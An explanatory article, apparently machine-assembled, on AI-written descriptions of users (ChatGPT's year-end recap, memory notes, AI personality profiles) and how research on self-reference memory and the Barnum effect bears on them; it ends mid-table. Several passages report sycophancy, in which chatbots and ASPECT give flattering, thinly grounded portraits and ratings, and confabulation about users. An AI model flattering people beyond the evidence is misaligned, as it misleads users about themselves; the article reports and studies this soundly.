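# AI-generated content about the user and its effect on self-concept

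## What is AI-generated content about the user, and what is a self-concept?

AI-generated content about the user is text, images or audio that an AI system makes about the person who receives it. Chatbots write descriptions of their users' personalities, streaming services turn a year of viewing into a story about the viewer, and parents can order a picture book with their child as the hero. A person's self-concept is what they believe about their own traits, abilities, roles and history. Psychologists have long studied how self-concept responds to what other people say, such as personality feedback or praise. Whether it responds in the same way to what an AI system says is a newer question, and most of the relevant chatbot experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

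### Your Year with ChatGPT

In December 2025 OpenAI added a year-end recap to ChatGPT called Your Year with ChatGPT, clearly modeled on Spotify Wrapped, the music service's yearly summary of what each customer listened to. Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel* (2025), a first-hand account by a heavy user, describes one recap page by page. The writer's recap opened with a short poem about the year that mentioned prepaid phone services, towers, alternate timelines and dinosaurs. It then gave the year's big themes (including "Creative Worlds" and "What-Ifs"), usage figures, a one-sentence description of the writer's chat style and a joke award, "Most Likely to Turn a Phone Plan into a Philosophy". It also included a user archetype, an image and a prediction for the next year.

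The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list* got pixel art and the archetype "the Navigator"; other users could be a "Visionary Voyager". The reviewer thought the format leaned more towards "personality mapping" than ranking. It still included plenty of numbers, such as the more than 8,000 messages the reviewer had sent that year and, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI launches "Your Year with ChatGPT"*, a count of the em dashes that user and chatbot had exchanged.

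OpenAI's FAQ page *Your Year with ChatGPT* limits the recap to consumer accounts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India (in India, free accounts did not qualify). Users had to switch on two settings, one that lets ChatGPT refer to saved facts about them and one that lets it refer to past chats. They also had to meet a minimum level of activity, which the FAQ does not specify. The recap opened only when a user clicked on it or asked for it, and the system wrote most of it at that moment.

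There was no clear sign of a 2026 edition of ChatGPT's official recap by the first week of December 2026. OpenAI's FAQ, in a copy from September, still covered only 2025. The 2025 edition came out around 22 December, so a second one could still follow. On 6 December, the Turkish news item *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (TGRT Haber, 2026) described a do-it-yourself version in which the user prompts ChatGPT to produce a 2026 recap with interests, goals and turning points. YouTube's 2026 recap also uses generative AI to find patterns in a person's viewing history and build a narrative from them, according to *YouTube Used AI to Make Your 2026 Recap Extremely Personal* (Torres, 2026), which relays reporting by *Wired*.

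### Kinds of content about the user

Recaps are only one form of AI-generated content about the user. The forms differ in who initiates them and in whether the content is presented as true, and both differences plausibly affect what a reader does with it.

| Kind | Who starts it | Fact or fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Description on request ("tell me something about myself I don't know") | The user asks outright | Fact |
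| Recap of a year or a longer history | The company offers it and the user opens it | Fact for the counts, half-joking for awards, archetypes and poems |
| Praise inside an ordinary answer | Nobody: the user asked about something else | Fact |
| Life story or memoir | The user, or a relative on their behalf | Fact |
| Story or picture starring the user | The user, or a parent for a child | Fiction, with a real name or face in it |

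The recap is the hardest of these to classify. It puts a label like "Visionary Voyager", which presumably nobody takes for a measurement, next to a message count, which is one. The same playful format contained the sentence about chat style that the Android Authority writer called a "correct read". Recaps can also contain praise. In 2024 Spotify gave listeners a podcast in which two synthetic hosts discussed the listener's year in music. According to 凤凰网's *你的音乐年度报告，怎么越来越有AI味了？* (2026), a Chinese article on how music recaps increasingly feel AI-generated, the hosts sometimes complimented the listener's taste. One post on X complaining about that year's Wrapped got more than 140,000 likes. The complaint was about the recap as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the compliments, but people evidently don't welcome flattering material about themselves in every form.

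Praise inside ordinary answers is easy to overlook because users aren't reading them to learn about themselves. Such praise can be a form of what researchers call sycophancy, in which an AI system agrees with, praises or excuses the user more than the facts support. Experimenters have begun to test how sycophancy affects people's self-ratings. Unrequested remarks about the user are not always flattering, though. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about ChatGPT's memory, shows a sample answer to a user who asked for an itinerary for a few free days in Singapore. The restaurant advice includes the remark that "you dislike cramped solo seating", and the answer later describes the user's need for air conditioning as "unusually strict".

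Stories and pictures are the only kind of AI-generated content about the user that is openly invented. At least at some ages, a child who reads an AI storybook about a dragon and a brave girl with the child's own name and face knows that the dragon is made up, but the girl's bravery is less clearly fictional.

AI-generated work that is not about the user can also change how people see themselves when they compare themselves with it. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people grew more confident in their own creative ability after seeing jokes, stories or art that they believed an AI, rather than a human peer, had made.

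### How a system writes about someone

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, produces text by continuing a prompt with words that are likely to come next. Its training gives it a great deal of general knowledge but no information about most private individuals. Anything specific to the user has to be in the prompt, so a product that writes about its users must first gather information about them.

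The first step is to collect material about the user. For a children's story, a name and a photo may be enough. A chatbot with a memory feature has far more to draw on, because it stores facts or past chats for use in later answers. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT kept "saved memories" from April 2024. These were short notes that it mostly wrote when a user told it to remember something, such as a coming trip. OpenAI says that in April 2025 it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past conversations and writes notes without being told to. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* that a more capable version of this process began to roll out in June 2026.

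Next, dreaming condenses years of chats into a set of notes, and users can read and correct a summary of these on a settings page. The system then puts such notes into a prompt with an instruction, such as to write a poem about the person's year or invent an award for them. (OpenAI's FAQ does not give the recap's instructions, so this step is an inference from how the memory feature works.) Finally, the model writes something that fits both the notes and the instruction.

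A description can go beyond its evidence when the model infers a trait from the topics of a user's chats. The recap told the Android Authority writer that they "speak with thoughtful curiosity, mixing realism, imagination, and humor". The chats presumably contained questions about science, history and daily life, but the log doesn't record "thoughtful curiosity". The model had to infer that trait from the topics, guided by how such descriptions usually sound. By contrast, anyone with the log can check a message count.

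The record is also lopsided, because it holds what a person typed to a chatbot, which may be mostly work. TechRadar's reviewer, who covers AI for a living, received a poem about constantly testing new AI features early. The poem describes the reviewer's job better than the reviewer as a person.

Errors can also enter when the system condenses information about the user. OpenAI's post on the newer memory gives the example of a note about an upcoming July visit to Singapore, which the system rewrites in the past tense once July is over. This is useful if the user took the trip, but if they cancelled and never mentioned it, the same kind of update could plausibly record a trip that never happened. The post does not discuss this case. Its three evaluations test whether the model recalls relevant facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, so a system could do well on all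 three and still misjudge someone's character.

Grounding is the engineering term for giving a model records about a person and having it write from them. Confabulation is when the model fills gaps in those records with fluent, confident invention. Good records leave less to invent, but most records don't contain enough for a model to follow an instruction to sum up a whole person in one sentence. In AI-written life stories, the model can invent entire memories. Once opened, a recap stays in the user's history as a conversation, and ChatGPT draws on past conversations, so a guess in one recap could in principle be used as evidence in the next year's. OpenAI's FAQ does not rule this out.

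### What could change in the reader

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers from human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), defines the self broadly as "an individual's internal concept of who they are" and finds that the papers frame it in six distinct ways. It adds that many of them discuss the idea "abstractly and vaguely". A claim that AI "changes people's sense of self" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to separate three that psychologists measure in different ways.

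Self-concept, in the sense given above, is the content of someone's beliefs about what they are like. Researchers usually measure it with trait ratings. In the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, a short and widely used questionnaire, people rate statements such as "I see myself as extraverted, enthusiastic" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). To detect a change, researchers collect ratings before and after people read something about themselves, and compare the shift with the shift in a group who read something else. The comparison group matters because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

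Self-esteem is how favourably people judge themselves overall. In the standard questionnaire, which the sociologist Morris Rosenberg published in 1965, respondents mark how far they agree with ten statements, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself". Either self-esteem or self-concept can change without the other. Someone who learns from a recap that they ask far more questions about history than about work might revise their picture of themselves a little but like themselves as much as before. A compliment might make someone feel better about themselves for an afternoon without changing what they believe they are like.

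Narrative identity is the life story a person tells to connect their past, present and expected future. Tick-box questions don't capture it well, so researchers ask for stories and code them. In the Life Story Interview, developed by the psychologist Dan McAdams, people divide their life into chapters and then describe particular scenes, such as a low point. They say what happened, who was there, what they felt, and what the scene says about them. Coders then look for set patterns such as redemption, in which something bad leads to something good, as in "Losing that job was awful, but it's how I ended up in nursing." The opposite pattern is contamination, as in "I lost that job and nothing was ever right again." Because the same event can be told either way, a memoir drafted by an AI system could matter even if every date in it is correct, since drafting it involves choosing how one event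 leads to another.

### Five steps from reading to lasting change

Several things have to happen for a description or compliment to have a lasting effect on someone, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Noticing.** The person takes in the statement and remembers it. Memory tests measure this.
2. **Accepting.** The person judges that the statement is true of them, which experimenters usually capture with an accuracy rating.
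3. **Changing the self-view.** Trait ratings, self-esteem scores or the coded life story move, relative to people who did not get the statement.
4. **Acting on it.** The person does something differently: takes on a harder task, say, or declines to apologise after a quarrel.
5. **Lasting.** The change is still there days or months later, which only a follow-up can show.

The steps are listed in this order for convenience. People sometimes act first and revise their view of themselves afterwards, and a remark may affect how someone sees themselves even if they rejected it. The difference between the second and third steps causes the most trouble in practice, because a reader who rates a description as highly accurate may be recognising what they already believed, in which case their self-concept hasn't changed.

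The Android Authority account shows how hard the steps are to tell apart in ordinary life. The writer noticed the recap, agreed with its description and concluded, half in jest, that they needed to get outside more. But the recap confirmed a worry they already had, since they had published a piece on how much time they spent on ChatGPT and had been cutting down for weeks before opening it. The usage figure, which put the writer in the top 1% for messages sent, also stung more than anything the model had written. *AI-Mediated Self* notes a similar reaction to older self-tracking tools such as fitness and mood trackers, which promised to reveal the user's "true self" and often produced anxiety and self-criticism. An experiment could separate the effect of the number from that of the prose by showing some people only the figure and others only the text. This anecdote cannot, and it has no follow-up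 to show whether the writer spent any more time outdoors.

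## Why do people notice and remember material about themselves?

People remember material better when they relate it to themselves. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect, and it is the main reason to expect readers to take in what an AI system writes about them. The effect is well established for single words. Most memory experiments were not designed to test whether remembering a statement about oneself leads to believing it.

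### The 1977 experiment

Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977), in *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, showed 32 students 40 adjectives, with a yes-or-no question before each one. There were four kinds of question, with ten adjectives for each. The students hadn't been told there would be a memory test, but at the end they had three minutes to write down every adjective they could remember.

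| Question | What it draws attention to | Average number of words recalled, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Big letters? | How the word looks | 0.34 |
| Rhymes with …? | How it sounds | 0.68 |
| Means same as …? | What it means | 1.33 |
| Describes you? | Whether it fits the student | 2.84 |

The students recalled about five of the 40 words, and more than half of those came from the question about themselves. They had also taken longest to answer that question, so extra study time might have explained the result. Rogers and colleagues checked this by comparing each student's slow and fast answers to the same kind of question, and found that students were no better at remembering the words they had spent longer on.

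### How large is the effect?

In *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, Symons and Johnson (1997) pooled 129 comparisons in a meta-analysis. People remembered words better after relating them to themselves than after thinking about the words' meaning (d = 0.65) or relating them to another person (d = 0.35), for example by answering "Does this word describe your mother?" Here d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score after self-reference is higher than about 74% of scores after tasks about meaning and about 64% of scores after tasks about another person.

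The smaller figure is more relevant because it's natural to compare a description of oneself with the same description of somebody else. It varied with the other person and the material. It was 0.20 when the other person was someone close to the participant, 0.53 for trait words and only 0.03 for nouns. The advantage also disappeared when participants knew that a test was coming. Personality descriptions are full of trait words and their readers don't expect a test, so in both respects they resemble the experiments that found an effect. However, chatbots usually write prose, and Symons and Johnson left out studies in which people read prose passages because the method was too unlike the rest.

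Newer results are similar. *The Self-Reference Effect on Memory Is Not Diminished in Autism* reports that 257 people remembered material about themselves better than material about another person, with an advantage of 0.74 when the task referred to the self explicitly and 0.40 when it did so only implicitly. A 2023 meta-analysis of 13 classroom studies found that self-reference improved learning by 0.40, although it seemed to backfire with negative material. People skimming a recap don't have to judge every sentence, so the figure for implicit reference is probably the better guide for them.

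### Why does it happen?

The leading explanation is elaboration. Someone deciding whether "stubborn" describes them may think of last week's argument or something a parent used to say, and each association gives them another way to recall the word. Another explanation, organisation, is that people group the words by how they relate to one another and to the self, so recalling one helps them recall the next.

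Symons and Johnson describe a 1988 experiment by Klein and Loftus that separated the effects of elaboration and organisation. Elaborating on each word helps more when the words on a list are obviously related, because people notice the connections anyway, while organising the words helps more when they are unrelated. Self-reference worked about as well as elaboration on the related list and about as well as organisation on the unrelated one, which suggests that it involves both. The pooled results are consistent with this, since self-reference had an advantage of 0.29 over tasks that encouraged both processes and above 0.5 over tasks that encouraged only one.

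On this account, people remember material about themselves better only because they know so much about themselves and use that knowledge so often. That would explain why the advantage shrinks when the comparison is with someone close. In *Influence of acculturation and cultural values on the self-reference effect*, East Asian participants in the United States scored 0.64 on a recognition test for material related to themselves, 0.59 for material related to someone close to them, and 0.46 for material related to a farm animal. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant.

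Attention may matter before any elaboration starts. A person's own name tends to attract their attention, although not in every experiment, and people then remember nearby material better. According to Kim and Philipps (2026), studies with adults and children have reliably replicated this advantage, but it depends on people consciously processing the name and the material at the same time. They don't have to judge whether the material describes them. Wong, Navangul and colleagues (2024) found that dividing people's attention weakened the effect, both when they judged themselves and when their name merely appeared. But elaboration also needs attention, so this result fits both explanations. Paff, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental Self-Reference Effect Requires Semantic Knowledge*, concluded that even when the name merely appears, the effect depends on knowing what the material means.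 If so, attracting attention is probably not enough.

A reward account holds that people remember material about themselves because it is pleasant, but pleasure is at most part of the explanation. The account predicts a larger memory advantage for flattering words, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Anacleto's *The Self-Reference Effect in the Visual and Auditory Modalities* (2025), 352 students recognised words they had judged in relation to themselves better than words they had judged in relation to Harry Potter, but they recognised positive words about themselves no better than negative ones. In *Self-positivity bias and/or other-negativity bias?*, 92 children and teenagers aged 10 to 14 did recognise the positive words about themselves better.

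All these accounts concern what happens when people first see the material. He, Han and Shi (2021), in *Self-Reference Effect Induced by Self-Cues Presented During Retrieval*, showed people abstract shapes and linked them to the self only later, during the memory test. The advantage still appeared, so elaboration when people first saw the shapes cannot explain it. A thesis, *Is The Self Reference Effect a Retrieval Practice Phenomenon?*, also examines whether retrieval explains the effect. But abstract shapes are very different from sentences about someone's character, and the support for elaboration and organisation comes from studies that used words.

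### Mine or Teddy's

In studies of young children, researchers often use ownership instead of self-description. In *Mine, Mine, Mine*, Axelsson, Dawson and colleagues (2018) taught 23 three-year-olds the names of four unfamiliar objects. A recorded voice named an object, and the child pointed to it among familiar things. The object then moved into one of two boxes on the screen while the voice said it was "yours" or "Teddy's". To test memory, the experimenters showed the child all four objects together and asked them to point to the one named.

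Right after the lesson, the children did better on the names of their own objects than on those in the other box. Four hours later and the next morning, they still scored above chance for both boxes, but the difference between the boxes was no longer significant. With 23 children and two objects per box, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting advantage.

The immediate result may also reflect a preference for pointing at one's own things. All four objects were on the screen, so a child with this preference would score higher on their own words and lower on Teddy's. The children did well on Teddy's words too, so any such preference cannot have been overwhelming. In *The ownership memory self-reference effect shifts recognition criterion but not recognition sensitivity*, Sparks and Kritikos (2024) found a related bias. Ownership changed how readily people said they recognised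 an item, but not how well they could tell old items from new ones.

Other work suggests that the self-reference effect can last. Symons and Johnson found that it tended to be larger when more time passed before the test. In *Self-reference promotes vocabulary learning in a foreign language* (2025), learners still had an advantage a week later. The effect may therefore have faded in the toddler experiment because of the children's age or the task. That experiment measured memory for object names, which is only indirect evidence about what children learn from personalised books and no evidence about how they see themselves.

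### Criticism is harder to recall

Adults tend to recall negative feedback poorly when it concerns traits central to how they see themselves, such as kindness and trustworthiness. *Mnemic Neglect* (Sedikides, Green and colleagues, 2016), named after this tendency, reviews the experiments on it. In the usual set-up, people read a list of behaviours, half good and half bad. Some participants read that "you" would do these things, and others read that a stranger called Chris would. A surprise recall test follows. Both groups read the same behaviours, so any difference in recall must come from whom the list describes.

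One of these experiments, which Sedikides and Green published in 2000, resembles receiving an AI-written profile. Participants answered 45 questions on a computer, supposedly from an established personality test. The screen showed the scoring advance to 100%, and the computer then presented a "personality profile" of things the person was likely to do, such as keeping secrets when asked to or making fun of others because of their looks. The experimenters had written these items in advance, but to participants the profile appeared to be the computer's work. Half of the participants were told that it described someone else. Those who thought it described them recalled the unflattering behaviours less well than the flattering ones.

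People can recognise criticism of themselves that they fail to recall. In *Forgotten but not Gone*, Green, Sedikides and Gregg (2008) gave students a recall test and then a recognition test, in which they sorted 64 behaviours into ones they had read and ones they hadn't. The students recalled the threatening behaviours poorly but recognised them as well as the others. An earlier experiment that Green and colleagues describe varied reading time. With two seconds per behaviour, people recalled criticism of themselves no worse than the other items. With eight seconds, they recalled everything better except that criticism. They seem to have used the extra time to think about the other items.

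The researchers attribute this to self-protection, in which people think less about threatening feedback and mentally set it apart as "not me". Another explanation is that most people think well of themselves, so the criticism is merely inconsistent with what they believe. Green and colleagues answer that people generally recall inconsistent behaviour more easily in studies of how they form impressions of others. That is a reasonable reply, though people may handle inconsistent information about themselves differently.

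Sedikides and Green (2009) intend their model for mixed feedback, such as a friend's compliment followed by a complaint. Applied to AI, it predicts that users will recall praise better than criticism. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that they are loyal to their friends and that they drop people who bore them. If someone asks a week later what it said, the user is more likely to mention the loyalty. If they reopen the chat, they will recognise both remarks.

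Several conditions could weaken this prediction:

- Neglect disappeared when people believed that the trait could change. Chatbots often put criticism as advice about what to work on, and users may remember that better.
- It depended on the criticism being clear evidence of an important fault. A remark that someone dislikes cramped restaurant seating hardly counts.
- It did not appear when the feedback came from someone close. Whether a chatbot that a person talks to every day counts as close is an open question.
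- Anxious people and people in low spirits show it less or not at all, so they may remember the criticism quite well.

Someone who remembers mainly the praise may come to believe the chatbot's assessment was kinder than it was. This mistake about what the chatbot wrote doesn't necessarily change what they think of themselves.

### Remembering is not believing

It would be easy to infer from all this that statements about oneself sink in and become part of one's self-concept. The 1977 data already give a reason for doubt. Rogers and colleagues recorded whether each student had answered yes or no to "Describes you?". After adjusting for the fact that yes answers were more common, they found that students recalled 30% of the words they had accepted and 29% of those they had rejected. A student who decided that "shy" was wrong about them remembered "shy" about as well as if they had agreed. (Accepted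 words did slightly better throughout the researchers' experiments, but after the adjustment the difference was usually not significant.)

Anacleto also found a difference in self-view without a difference in memory. Students who scored high on a depression questionnaire accepted fewer positive words as descriptions of themselves than the other students did (about 9.4 of 15, compared with 11.1) and slightly more negative ones. But the two groups did equally well on the recognition test for both positive and negative words.

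What people believe about themselves can also affect what they remember. In an unpublished experiment that Rogers and colleagues summarise, people rated how well 84 adjectives described them. Two and a half months later, they studied half of the adjectives and then tried to pick those out from the full set. The better an unstudied adjective fitted their self-description, the more often they wrongly thought they had just studied it. A user who thinks they remember a recap calling them curious may likewise be remembering their own opinion of themselves.

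Poor recall of a criticism doesn't prove that it had no effect, either. Someone could forget the criticism and still feel a little less sure that they are kind. Recall and recognition tests can't detect that change.

None of the experiments described here tested memory for text that a language model had written about the reader. A test could have a model write a profile from each person's chats and give it to both that person and a stranger, so that both read the same wording. Both would rate themselves on the relevant traits before and after reading, and take a surprise recall test a week later. If people's self-ratings changed mainly on the traits described in statements they could still recall, memory would be a plausible explanation for the change in self-concept. If people recalled the statements well but their ratings did not change, the self-reference effect would be improving their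 memory without changing what they believe about themselves.

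## Why do people accept a machine's description of them as accurate?

People often accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular, even though the statements would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. But AI systems can also infer real personality traits from what people write or say, so a high accuracy rating for an AI-written profile doesn't by itself show whether the rating comes from the Barnum effect, good inference or both.

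### Thirty-nine identical sketches

The psychologist Bertram Forer ran the classic experiment in his introductory psychology class and described it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). At their own request, 39 students took a personality test he had developed. A week later Forer handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly taken from a newsstand astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life". The students were sitting two seats apart for a quiz, so nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

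The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Forer's own table lists one rating of 2, four of 3, eighteen of 4 and sixteen of 5, for an average of 4.26. Some sources give 4.30 instead. They may have rounded the figure or confused it with the students' average rating of the test itself, which was 4.31.

The students then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13. Nearly all (38) agreed that they tended to be self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Sixteen students had rated the sketch as perfect but only two accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 gave top marks to a description they thought was partly wrong or doubtful. Forer concluded that people's overall judgments of a sketch are more misleading than their judgments of single statements.

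Forer called the result a demonstration of gullibility, which is a little unfair to the students. In their review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out that people accept many of these statements because the statements are true and because people have nothing to compare them with. Most people are critical of themselves at times, for example. The students mistakenly treated a true statement as evidence that the test had discovered something about them.

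When researchers ask directly, people can often distinguish a description that is accurate from one that is specific to them. In a 1977 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, students called a generic profile accurate but did not think it described them as unique individuals. A later experiment by Harris and Greene compared three profiles: a generic one, one based on the student's real scores on a personality inventory, and one based on those scores reversed. The students rated the generic profile as the most accurate and the least individual. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges AI-written profiles by accuracy ratings, because a profile can rate highly without containing any information about the reader.

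The Barnum effect still occurs. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, Gonthier and Thomassin (2024) gave a fake online test to 2,269 psychology students across five year groups. The students were told that the test was validated and state-of-the-art, according to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*. Before they learned of the deception, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists. The average rating was 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 4.31 when Forer's students rated their test in 1949. The drop doesn't show that students have become more sceptical, because Forer's students had asked for their test and got the results from their own teacher.

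### What makes people more accepting?

People accept a description more readily if they believe someone made it for them. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1972 experiment in which Snyder and Larson told some participants that a profile was specifically about them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate, and most later experiments had the same result. AI-generated content about the user is nearly always presented as specific to them. For example, anyone who opens a recap knows it is based on their own activity.

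In almost all the experiments that Dickson and Kelly reviewed, people accepted favourable profiles more readily than unfavourable ones. Vanity may not fully explain this, because changing how favourable a statement is also changes how many people it fits. "Your friends like you" is true of more people than "Your friends avoid you", so a reader who accepts the first and rejects the second may be right about both.

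Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, found the same preference when people thought an AI system had made the statements. The 238 participants filled in questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. They then read invented predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half received positive predictions and half negative ones. Those with positive predictions rated them as more valid, reliable, useful and personalised. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones. A reflective thinking style made no significant difference, so it is not safe to assume that careful thinkers are immune.

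The status of the source generally has little effect on whether people accept a description of themselves. Dickson and Kelly found that people accepted profiles from inexperienced students about as readily as from psychologists. The exception was unfavourable feedback, which people accepted more readily from someone of high status. Whether a human or a computer had supposedly scored the test also made no clear difference. Baillargeon and Danis predicted in 1984 that people would accept criticism more readily from a computer because of computers' prestige, but found no evidence for this.

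These older results give little reason to think that people believe a description just because a machine produced it. However, the computers in those experiments only scored tests or printed results. A chatbot may have talked with the user for months and can refer to things they told it, which could make its descriptions more convincing than a printout from the 1980s.

### Horoscopes with a few facts in them

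In October 2024, many users asked ChatGPT to tell them something they might not know about themselves. The programmer Simon Willison tried this and described the result in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024). He usually kept the memory feature off, so ChatGPT had only a few notes about him. The notes listed some open-source projects, including one for using language models in a terminal, and mentioned that he programmed in Python on a Mac and did public speaking and consulting.

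ChatGPT used these notes to write that Willison consistently blended "efficiency with creativity" and might not fully recognise this balance in himself. It also praised his "natural ability" to make tools that were "technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". The notes contained nothing about how robust the tools were, let alone about natural ability. Willison compared the portrait with the notes and concluded that the deep-sounding praise meant only that he had mentioned some projects.

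Unlike Forer's sketch, the portrait in Willison's example named real projects, so as a whole it would not have fitted anybody else. The praise would have fitted most programmers, but the details made it seem based on close study of one person. Dickson and Kelly raise the possibility, as a topic for research, that one or two strikingly accurate statements can lead people to accept everything around them, which describes the risk in this case well.

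ChatGPT's memory now gives it much more to work from than Willison's few notes. Willison acknowledged that someone with a longer and more personal history might get a better-grounded answer. He also thought that even a weak description could help people reflect, as a horoscope can, if they first read what the system had stored about them.

*Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media posts about fortune-telling with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Many of the users who took a clear position called its readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to people's tendency to look for confirmation of what they already believe. The posts are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to write about an astonishing reading than a dull one.

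*Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) found through interviews that people read their own experiences into generic statements, and that the readings mostly reinforced what they were already inclined to do. One interviewee accepted a reading and put off resigning because it matched worries they already had, so it may have told them nothing new.

### Twenty-five out of 26

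Blyler and Seligman (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could write a convincing story of someone's life and character from a sample of their thoughts. Each of the 26 participants wrote down 50 passing thoughts over 48 hours. The researchers gave these to the model with details such as age, work and family status, and it wrote a personal narrative for each participant. Twenty-five of the 26 rated their narrative as completely or mostly accurate. Nineteen found it somewhat or very surprising, and 19 said they had learned or become aware of something about themselves.

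The researchers took this as evidence that the narratives were accurate, but each participant rated only text about themselves, so we can't tell how they would have rated a narrative about someone else. Suppose a narrative tells a 20-year-old student that they care deeply about their friends and worry about whether they are working hard enough. The student would probably call it mostly accurate, and so would their flatmate if given the same text. In Forer's class, 34 of 39 students gave a 4 or a 5 to a sketch that contained no information about them. A result of 25 out of 26 is consistent with GPT-4 having understood the participants well, but we would expect roughly the same result if it had written something pleasant and general.

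The answers about surprise and learning are inconclusive, because someone might be surprised by what the narrative revealed or by a chatbot's ability to write it. The participants were also unusually willing, since only 31 of the 95 people who completed the first survey went on to record their thoughts.

Participants did not accept everything the model wrote. In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave each narrative to GPT-4 in a new session and asked it for 25 thoughts that such a person might have. Only 14 of the 26 participants rated these as completely or mostly accurate. Individual thoughts may be easier to reject because they are more specific than a narrative. They may also have been less accurate, since the model wrote them from its own summary. A comparison text would also have helped to distinguish these explanations.

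### How well can models judge personality?

Researchers usually check an AI system's judgement of someone's personality against a questionnaire that the person fills in. They measure agreement with a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Most use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low moods).

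*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), an early test with GPT-4, had 566 people chat with a bot for 15 messages each. The results depended heavily on the bot's instructions.

| What the bot was told to do | Average correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Find out about the user's Big Five traits | 0.443 |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 |
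| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 |

The two measures shared about 20% of their variation between people (the squared correlation) when the bot was looking for personality traits, and about 1% when it was acting as an ordinary assistant. A yearly recap draws on ordinary chats, but on far more than 15 messages.

Newer models given better material judge personality well. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score people's traits from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's own questionnaire answers at least as closely as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. Averaging the scores from all seven models gave the closest match. The scores also helped predict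 people's daily behaviour and mental health, so the models were not just reproducing how people answer questionnaires. Blyler and Seligman collected material similar to these streams of thought, which makes it plausible that GPT-4 had picked up something real about their participants.

Other material has given worse results. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used interviews with 518 people about their daily lives and stressful experiences. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini, a small model, for personality scores, its answers agreed only weakly and inconsistently with the questionnaires. Another small model did much better after it was trained on interviews paired with people's scores, reaching a correlation of 0.718 for conscientiousness in its best run. The interviews came from five groups, including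 firefighters and people with multiple sclerosis, so some of the trained model's accuracy may have come from recognising which group a person belonged to. Asking a model without this training is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to describe them.

People may not be able to tell when a system describes them accurately, even if it is fairly accurate overall. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot and then complete a standard questionnaire. The two methods' scores correlated between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on the trait, and their average scores for agreeableness and extraversion differed significantly. Participants still rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Those who thought one set was accurate also tended to think the other was, which suggests that some people accept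 descriptions of themselves more readily than others do. With only 33 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest preference for one method.

### When people can check the evidence

People become more critical when they see specific claims next to the evidence for them. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) built ASPECT, a system that rates how someone communicates at work. Twenty employees of one large organisation let it process 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chat messages. A language model looked for examples of particular habits and rated each person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot." The employees rated themselves on the same statements before seeing the system's ratings. They then compared the two sets of ratings while viewing excerpts from their conversations and the model's reasons.

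The system's rating matched the employee's for 24% of the statements, and the two differed by 1.39 points on average. Shang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the system's ratings and each employee's own ratings, which averaged 0.39.

Some of that figure may reflect what most people have in common rather than insight into individuals. Few employees say that they snap at colleagues, and most say that they think before they speak, so a system that gave everyone the same sensible ratings would also get a positive correlation. A better check is whether the system could tell which employees had more of a trait than others. It did this moderately well for expressiveness (0.48) but poorly for preciseness (0.18), and the correlation was near zero for many narrower traits.

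ASPECT's ratings also tended to be flattering. It rated people 1.69 points higher on preciseness than they rated themselves, and 0.40 points lower on verbal aggressiveness. When it found no examples of a habit, it gave a low rating by default, which produced some of its agreement with employees about unpleasant traits.

The researchers classified 411 reviews in which an employee considered one narrow trait, such as humour or talkativeness:

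| What the employee decided | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| The two ratings already agreed | 141 |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the system's | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Adopted the system's rating | 31 |
| Unsure, or gave no clear decision | 55 |

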